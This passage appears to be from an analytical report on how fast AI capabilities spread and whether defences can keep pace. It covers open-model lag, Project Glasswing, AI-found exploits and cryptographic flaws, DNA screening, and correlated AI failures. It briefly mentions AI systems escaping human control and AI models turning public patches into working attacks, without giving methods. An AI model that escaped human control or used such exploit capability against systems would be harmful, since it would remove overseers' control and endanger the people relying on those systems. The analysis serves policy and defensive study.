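| General, Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3, mid-2026 | 95 days |
| General, Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| General, Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
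| Hacking, AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Barry | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's figures measure the lag on the day each model's weights came out. That lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

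The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, 130 days behind, so the figures for late 2026 are within or close to the earlier range. The lag in hacking seems to have narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. The leading models improved enormously over this period, so a roughly steady lag means that the abilities available to everyone did too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They thought that by August 2026 GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks that had brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion.

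The true lag may well be longer than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see. The newsletter Interconnects similarly suggests that a related index from Artificial Analysis probably represents the frontier poorly and makes open-weight models look closer than they are. Companies may also have reached a given score with private models long before they released a model that could match it. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not make the special effort to get the best out of them that a serious attacker would make.

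An average can also hide large differences between skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 had about the same general ability as a closed model from December 2025 but hacked about as well as one from February 2026. Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general ability would suggest. It was only about three months behind on Raschka's general measure, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models in hacking when AISI and CAISI tested it together. The article suggests that distillation may be the reason. If so, imitation may spread some skills faster than others, depending on what rivals ask the models they copy. AISI warns that its results don't apply to other capabilities, so they don't show how fast a dangerous skill in biology would spread.

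### How long the abilities of Claude Mythos stayed exclusive

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected partners use it. This provided an unusually clear test of how fast a capability spreads. Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers 16 days later. AISI counted both models' results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports that AISI thought Mythos's results were probably a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, rather than "a breakthrough specific to one model". That would explain the short delay, since every leading developer is working on those improvements. It also means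 that a company can't reliably restrict access to a dangerous skill by choosing not to sell it, unless its competitors do the same.

Open-weight developers took longer. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos had set, and its weights were public by early autumn. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with a later Mythos model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The two did about equally well, though neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot released its model's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. AISI concludes that open-weight models' lag in hacking has stayed roughly the same since July.

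Lambert is mainly interested in whether disaster followed. He first argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, because more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3 he could find little public evidence that much had changed. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of that month he still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. A few weeks is a short time to judge, and attackers may not advertise what they can do. But he and the people who raised the alarm disagree about how much harm the capability does, while both expected it to spread quickly.

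### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, and they argue that rapid progress in the first does little to speed up the other two.

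Their historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. These changes required experiments in one industry after another.

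Safety concerns slow the spread further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. For example, a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

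They also think that widely cited statistics overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI spreads. Doctors can use a chatbot today even though their hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, and one survey found that 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Because language models are so general and interact with people much as a human assistant would, they fit into existing jobs without requiring changes like a new factory layout. The group also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other adopters. AI companies face little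 regulation and know how to use their own models, so little stops them from using AI to build better AI.

The survey of doctors is only a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it counts doctors who use AI but doesn't measure how much they rely on it. The AI Futures Project responds that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. A government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence that AI is being adopted faster than electricity was, because customers seldom pay tens of billions of dollars a year for something they barely use. But much of that money comes from programming, where people can install a new tool in an afternoon and test the results easily. Even the AI Futures Project accepts that factories will face more barriers. It seems quite possible that AI companies will transform their own work within a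 few years while hospitals take decades.

### Why misuse doesn't have to wait

The dispute matters a great deal for how soon society will depend on AI or hand decisions over to it, but much less for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves stress that adoption "is about software use, not availability", and an attacker only needs the tool to be available. A criminal group doesn't have to retrain a workforce, satisfy a regulator or convince a medical director. It can also tolerate a tool that usually fails, if failed attempts take little money or effort and don't get the group caught.

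Slow adoption may even help attackers. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the web browser Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. One of the attacks could take files from the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page. The defenders had already solved the problem, but most people did not yet have the solution. (Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it.)

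Part of the argument for slow adoption does apply to attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so AI systems can't simply read it. A lack of tacit skill may also have held back the beginners in the virus laboratory trial. The need for tacit knowledge protects much less against attacks that take place entirely on computers, where a model can do most of the work itself.

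### Would AGI spread as fast?

Nobody can measure the lag for AGI, but there are good reasons to expect it to differ from today's. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives several reasons it might grow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can buy. The leaders can also run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. This advantage was small in April, but Epoch expected it to grow. And the leaders could stop selling their best models to the general public, which would leave rivals with less to distil. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

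On the other hand, Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad or smuggle in chips, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. A breakthrough that greatly reduced the need for computing power could also let a follower catch up, at least for a while.

The lag also depends on whether companies keep publishing weights, and their policies change. Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly for open models in 2024, but Meta has since moved towards closed ones. Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu moved towards open models after the success of DeepSeek-R1. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the best American open-weight alternative would be Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on December 3, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag would therefore grow by about three months at first, and by more if Amazon failed to keep up.

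### Could many people build unsafe AGI before anyone builds a safe one?

Bergal described a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anybody can build a safe one. She thought this particularly likely under four conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software limits AI progress more than computing power does.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
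- Organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, so nobody can get far ahead.

The condition about secrecy mostly holds. In 2026 the leaders are only months ahead of their followers, and the methods behind reasoning models did not stay exclusive for long. It is still unknown whether safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI. Removing a model's refusals is clearly easier than making them permanent, but Bergal's "unsafe" seems to cover both models that refuse nothing and models that would escape human control, and a model that refuses nothing would not necessarily escape control.

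The condition that software matters more than computing power does not seem to hold. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so testing even a clever idea takes a lot of it. Individuals have more computing power than they did in 2020, and within a year they can run models at home that match today's best, but they are still far from being able to train a leading model.

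That makes Bergal's scenario unlikely in its original form. But her conditions leave out open-weight releases. One company with enough computing power could train an AGI and publish its weights, and everyone else could then download it even if they couldn't have built it. How widely AGI spreads may therefore depend more on what the few companies that can build it decide to release than on how many people can build it.

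Bergal also mentioned a related scenario that looks closer to the present situation. Somebody builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect society well enough from the unsafe ones that others build soon afterwards. If the present lag persisted, the owners of the safe system would have roughly half a year to prepare.

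## Could defence keep pace with attack?

Half a year of warning would be very useful if AI helped defenders more than attackers. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. The idea comes from the study of war, where a common measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defences. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to defeat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1.

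Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half of a border does little good, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the budget to finish the wall makes the defender much more than twice as safe. Their example is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan exploited the gap.

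### When more effort helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled ground invasions and hacking that relies on undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra investment by the two sides helps attackers while investment is low, and helps defenders once it is high enough.

Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender each search it and find flaws at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If each side finds one, there is a 90 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's, so the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the defender will on average have missed half of the attacker's, which leaves 2.5. If each finds eight, the attacker can expect 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. With *N* flaws, of which each side finds *x*, the attacker can expect *x*(*N* − *x*)/*N* usable flaws. This number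 rises until each side has found half of the flaws, then falls.

At first, the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker's discoveries are of little use.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, so real defenders must also find flaws faster than programmers create them. It also assumes that the two searches are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when using the same AI tools. The pattern also holds only if weak points are limited in number and a defender can cover nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets their conditions.

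In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues from history that new technology seldom shifts the balance between attack and defence, citing death rates in war, which show no obvious long-run trend. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. That seems right, because deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight. A weapon that frightened everyone out of going to war would reduce deaths even if it made attacking far easier.

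### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view that AI will change the economy slowly, but he thinks its dangers in hacking and biology justify "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous.

Critics of nonproliferation answer that it is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical chokepoint. AI has no such chokepoint. Governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and probably paid access to capable closed ones. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat the system, and a society that had relied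 on it would have few other defences.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why the restrictions would have to keep growing as any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. A government can track the most advanced AI by monitoring a few enormous data centres, but to stop novices from getting help to hack a power grid, it would have to monitor more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

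Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated bug-finding. For years, programmers have used tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. These tools find flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defence, because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that society adjusted painfully to internet attacks. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

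Free bug-finding tools such as fuzzers are a weaker precedent than they look. They were fairly safe partly because most people did not know how to exploit the bugs they found. A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash makes an attack possible. AI models can now do much of that work, as Epoch AI's researchers found when GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks.

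*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out clearly what resilience would involve. In its scheme, someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, and someone uses it, causing initial damage that leads to wider harm. Restrictions on AI act on development and spread. Adaptation assumes that both will happen and tries to avoid harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects.

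In one example, criminals use AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's employees, hoping to steal its files and sell them to a foreign state. The company can avoid some of these attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot trust what the thieves have stolen. These measures also work against criminals who write their own emails. But every company has to take them itself, whereas a restriction on one AI developer covers all of its customers.

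Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". Suppose a private model proves able to help a novice attack the power grid. Until a freely available model can do the same, governments can teach electricity companies what to expect and plan how to restore power, while software firms use the private model to build defences. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, or by forecasting the capability so that preparations start sooner. Toner therefore supports limited nonproliferation to gain time. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short term, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Permanent restrictions, however, would concentrate power in ways that temporary ones might not.

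Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more concerned with which technologies people develop. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he wants to speed up technology in general, but especially technology that improves the ability to defend rather than to do harm. He also wants it to be decentralised and democratic. Better indoor air filtration is a good example. It would reduce the spread of almost any airborne disease, natural or engineered, and is of no use to an attacker. Many technologies are harder to classify. A model that finds software flaws is defensive or offensive depending on who runs it and who gets the results first.

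### Why defence may lag

Attackers can start as soon as they have a tool, but defence often requires a law, a budget or the agreement of thousands of organisations. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human institutions speed up much less. If events had moved ten times faster during the Cuban missile crisis, governments would have had 31 hours to settle it instead of thirteen days.

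Institutions can be slow to act even when the facts are clear. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after the harm was widely known. They worry that AI could create problems faster than society can respond, and that some damage could be irreversible.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. This is a serious problem for their position, because they are asking a government they consider bad at building resilience to do a lot of it quickly.

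Biological attacks are hard to defend against partly because a contagious germ spreads without any help from the attacker, while people have to organise every part of the protection. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. Regulators approved the first widely tested vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast for vaccine development, but the virus had by then reached almost every country. Software companies are much better placed because they can send a finished fix to millions of computers overnight.

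### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing comes close to a real test of the adaptation buffer. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before others had similar models. They had about five months before GLM-5.3 reached the same level. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic opened it to roughly 150 more organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

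According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds from April to July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

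Fixing flaws has gone much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers and knew of 629 fixes, or about one for every eight reports. Human review limits how many flaws Anthropic can report. The maintainers are overloaded too, and by May some had asked the company to slow down.

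These numbers have drawn a lot of criticism. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217 as the total for the whole project, which is too low because Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox by May while testing Mythos.

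The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5 percent high or critical in severity, while the maintainers considered 51.3 percent that serious (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck had also tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that had been used in attacks. That is good news, but it is weak evidence about the flaws that are still secret.

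The slow pace of repair matters because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose instead that it stays usable until somebody fixes it. With the same 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker can then expect the following numbers of usable flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes one in eight |
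|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 8.75 |

If attackers and defenders share improvements in AI bug-finding, those improvements eventually defeat the attacker only if the defender fixes more than half of the flaws it finds. If it fixes less than half, each improvement helps the attacker, even when the defender has found every flaw. The fix rate for open-source software is about one in eight. It should rise, since many of the reports are recent and Anthropic may not know about every fix. But fixes also have to reach users, and attackers can study them in the meantime.

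Companies that repair their own code do far better. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic explains that they could change their own software without going through volunteers. The organisations most at risk are probably those Kapoor and Narayanan list as under-defended, such as schools, hospitals and small government agencies. They have few security staff and depend on software that somebody else has to fix.

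### The HAWK signature scheme

Defence is much easier when somebody finds a flaw before anyone depends on the system. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a website or message is authentic. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It had occasional guidance from one researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise a disguised geometric grid, and Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the grid. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor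 of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. No website had to change anything, because nobody was using HAWK. The designers did not regard the attack as a crisis. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), several earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week.

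The same project ran into the bottleneck that had slowed Glasswing. Mythos also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Finding the attack took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it worked. If Mythos had found a practical attack on the full cipher, people would have had to check it and replace AES almost everywhere before anyone else found the attack.

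### Screening and early detection in biology

Defenders in biology have fewer ways to fix the underlying weakness, because the human immune system can't be updated the way software can. They mostly try to stop attackers from getting what they need, or to detect an outbreak early. Unlike the participants in the virus laboratory trial, a real attacker might have to order DNA from a manufacturer, which can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The biology experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute expected compulsory screening, together with safeguards on AI models, to remove most of the extra risk from AI.

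President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a US framework under which federally funded researchers would buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening among the things governments should do.

AI also makes screening harder. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software did not recognise their DNA. They worked with the software's makers to improve it, but about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work still got through. As with the flaw in HAWK, defenders found the weakness first and mostly repaired it. However, the repair protects people only if DNA companies install it, and an attacker needs only one company that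 does not screen.

Monitoring programmes can detect an outbreak early without knowing what an attacker will use. Some sequence all the genetic material in sewage samples and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. If infections double every three days, a system that notices an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease, rather than one in 1,000, gains about ten days. That could be enough time to hand out stockpiled masks, but it is far too short to develop a vaccine. Toner therefore suggests stockpiling protective equipment and working on drugs and vaccines that act against many viruses. Such measures would protect against germs that nobody has thought of yet. Most of them need years of investment, and society would have to pay for them before it knew whether an attack would come.

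### Threats that leave no time to learn

Society has usually adapted to new technology by suffering some harm and then correcting its mistakes. Computer worms have caused billions of dollars in damage, and programmers responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster updates. There is good reason to expect the same for AI-assisted fraud and most ordinary hacking, where attacks are frequent, victims can recover, and defenders learn from each attack. Successful adaptation is less certain for attacks on hospitals and power grids, because the organisations that run them may not install fixes in time, even though fixes often exist.

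The claim that society will adapt is mostly a hope in the case of an engineered pandemic. The first successful attack could be the catastrophe, so defenders would have to prepare without learning from earlier ones. The argument for resilience also doesn't automatically extend to AI systems that escape human control. Toner explicitly excludes them because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Even for misuse, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances" if very fast progress brings several new threats at once.

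How often new threats appear also affects whether the high-risk condition would last. If each dangerous capability became widely available six months after it first appeared, and society needed two years from that first appearance to build a defence, each capability would leave society exposed for 18 months. If a new one appeared every year, society would always be exposed to at least one, even though it eventually built a defence against each. If defences took only nine months to build, society would be exposed for three months of each year.

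## Does dependence on automated systems make society fragile?

Most of the threats discussed so far need an attacker, but a society that relied on AI to run its hospitals, farms and power grids could also be badly harmed by an ordinary mistake. The argument is that AI takes over work in essential services because it is cheaper or better than people. The people who did the work then lose their skills or retire, and organisations discard the manual procedures they used to fall back on. Many services come to use the same few models and suppliers, so one flaw can make them all fail or produce wrong results at once, and the damage spreads to whatever depends on them. There is good evidence that AI systems share flaws, mixed evidence that people lose their skills, and very little evidence that the result would be a catastrophe rather than a brief disruption.

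### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex interactions between parts let small faults combine in ways that no designer or operator foresaw. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't stop a problem before it spreads. A nuclear power plant has both properties. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to fix problems, and a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand.

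Perrow thought that engineers often make matters worse by adding warnings and safeguards, because each one adds complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

His "high-risk" technologies were those that could kill hundreds of people at once, according to Ohio University's *Book Review*, so the theory alone does not predict anything as large as a catastrophe in the sense used here. Health care researchers more often cite high-reliability theory, a more optimistic rival, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019). That theory draws on organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have avoided disasters despite being complex and tightly coupled.

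Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that AGI could make many more systems tightly coupled. They think societies have survived bad and contradictory decisions partly because decisions were slow and their effects mostly local. AGI would speed up decisions and link the economy, politics and supply chains more closely, leaving less time to correct mistakes. Their examples include the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms reacting to each other within milliseconds sent American share prices plunging. They recommend compulsory delays before large or irreversible automated decisions, and boundaries between systems so that a failure in finance, for example, doesn't spread to food distribution.

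This is plausible, but Sornette and colleagues do not measure how much coupling AI has added so far. The Flash Crash also suggests that the slack automation removes can sometimes be put back. Prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, and regulators later made exchanges pause trading in shares whose prices move too fast.

### The fragile world hypothesis

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, a black ball is a single technology that would destroy civilisation by default. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), the risk researcher David Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse even without a black ball, because useful technologies accumulate and come to depend on each other. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

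He starts from a simple model in which a system needs all *N* of its parts. If part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). If each part fails 1 percent of the time, a system with five parts fails about 5 percent of the time, and one with fifty parts fails about 39 percent of the time. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, an internet connection and software on a distant server. If the server fails, the farm may be unable to irrigate, and its neighbours probably have the same problem.

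Companies have some reason to prevent such failures, but they will spend less on reliability than society would like, because a company that goes bankrupt loses only what it owns, however much harm its failure does to everyone who relied on it. Manheim adds that moderate spending could make things worse, because if failures become rarer without disappearing, people have time to build much more on a weak component before they discover the weakness.

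Shared dependencies can also be hard to see. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had closed. Research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 percent of companies' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain.

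Fragile systems are not enough for a collapse. Manheim thinks it also requires that:

- people cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones, for example because the old equipment and expertise are gone;
- failures are rare enough for systems to grow far beyond what people can maintain or replace before one happens;
- failures either set each other off or share a single cause.

He considers all of these plausible and at least partly supported by evidence. But he also lists assumptions the hypothesis depends on, and AGI could plausibly overturn two of them. The first is that fragility is hard to find. AI is already very good at finding flaws in software, and might do the same for supply chains. The second is that society will never have enough spare resources to make robustness easy to achieve. AGI might create them, though Manheim notes that fierce competition could use them up. Project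 Glasswing is a reason for some pessimism, since most of the flaws it found in open-source software stayed unrepaired for months.

### Common-mode failures and cascades

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes common-mode failures, which come from a shared flaw, from cascades, in which one service's failure disrupts others. Both can happen together, but several services failing at the same time does not show that one brought down the rest. Variety protects against common-mode failures, while stockpiles and barriers between systems protect against cascades.

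On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused both a common-mode failure and a cascade. The same fault crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes then led airlines to cancel thousands of flights, and Delta took days to recover because it had lost track of its crews. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The software was there to protect the computers, so the outage fits Perrow's argument that safety systems can themselves cause accidents.

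Backup systems offer much less protection when they share a weakness. Suppose a hospital has three backup systems, each of which fails 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But suppose all three contain the same part, which fails 0.1 percent of the time and takes them all down when it does. They then fail together about one time in a thousand, even though each backup still fails 1 percent of the time. Adding a fourth backup with the same part would barely lower that rate.

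Sharing a supplier can concentrate disruption without increasing its average amount. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals loses its patient records one day in every 1,000. On average, one hospital a day has no records, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, that hospital can send its patients to a nearby one. If all the hospitals use one supplier, they all lose their records on the same day, about once every 1,000 days, and have no unaffected hospital to send patients to.

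AI companies already share suppliers that their customers seldom think about. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A business using one as a backup for the other would have lost both. A month earlier, part of Amazon's cloud service in Virginia failed for about 15 hours after two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database. The automation could not undo the deletion, so engineers fixed it by hand.

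### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models running on separate computers may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

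*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same pattern in newer work. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

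The most important number for safety is how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this rate can't be calculated from how similar each pair of models is. He gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong (5.2 percent). A standard statistical model, fitted to how often each pair failed together, predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but a regulator who checked the models two at a time would probably underestimate it.

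People also share mistakes, especially on hard questions, though perhaps less than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models it tested are older, but the other studies suggest that better models are more alike.

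Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show what this could do to a market. They split each AI trader's behaviour into a part that pushes the price towards an asset's true value and a remainder. Suppose there are *N* traders, the remainder has variance *σ*² for each of them, and the average correlation between any two is *ρ*. The variance of the average remainder is then

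(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Adding traders shrinks the first term, because their quirks cancel out, but not the second, which does not depend on *N*. Across seven models, the second term was about half the variance of a single model. More capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, but a test with only seven models could easily have missed the effect that Kim and colleagues found.

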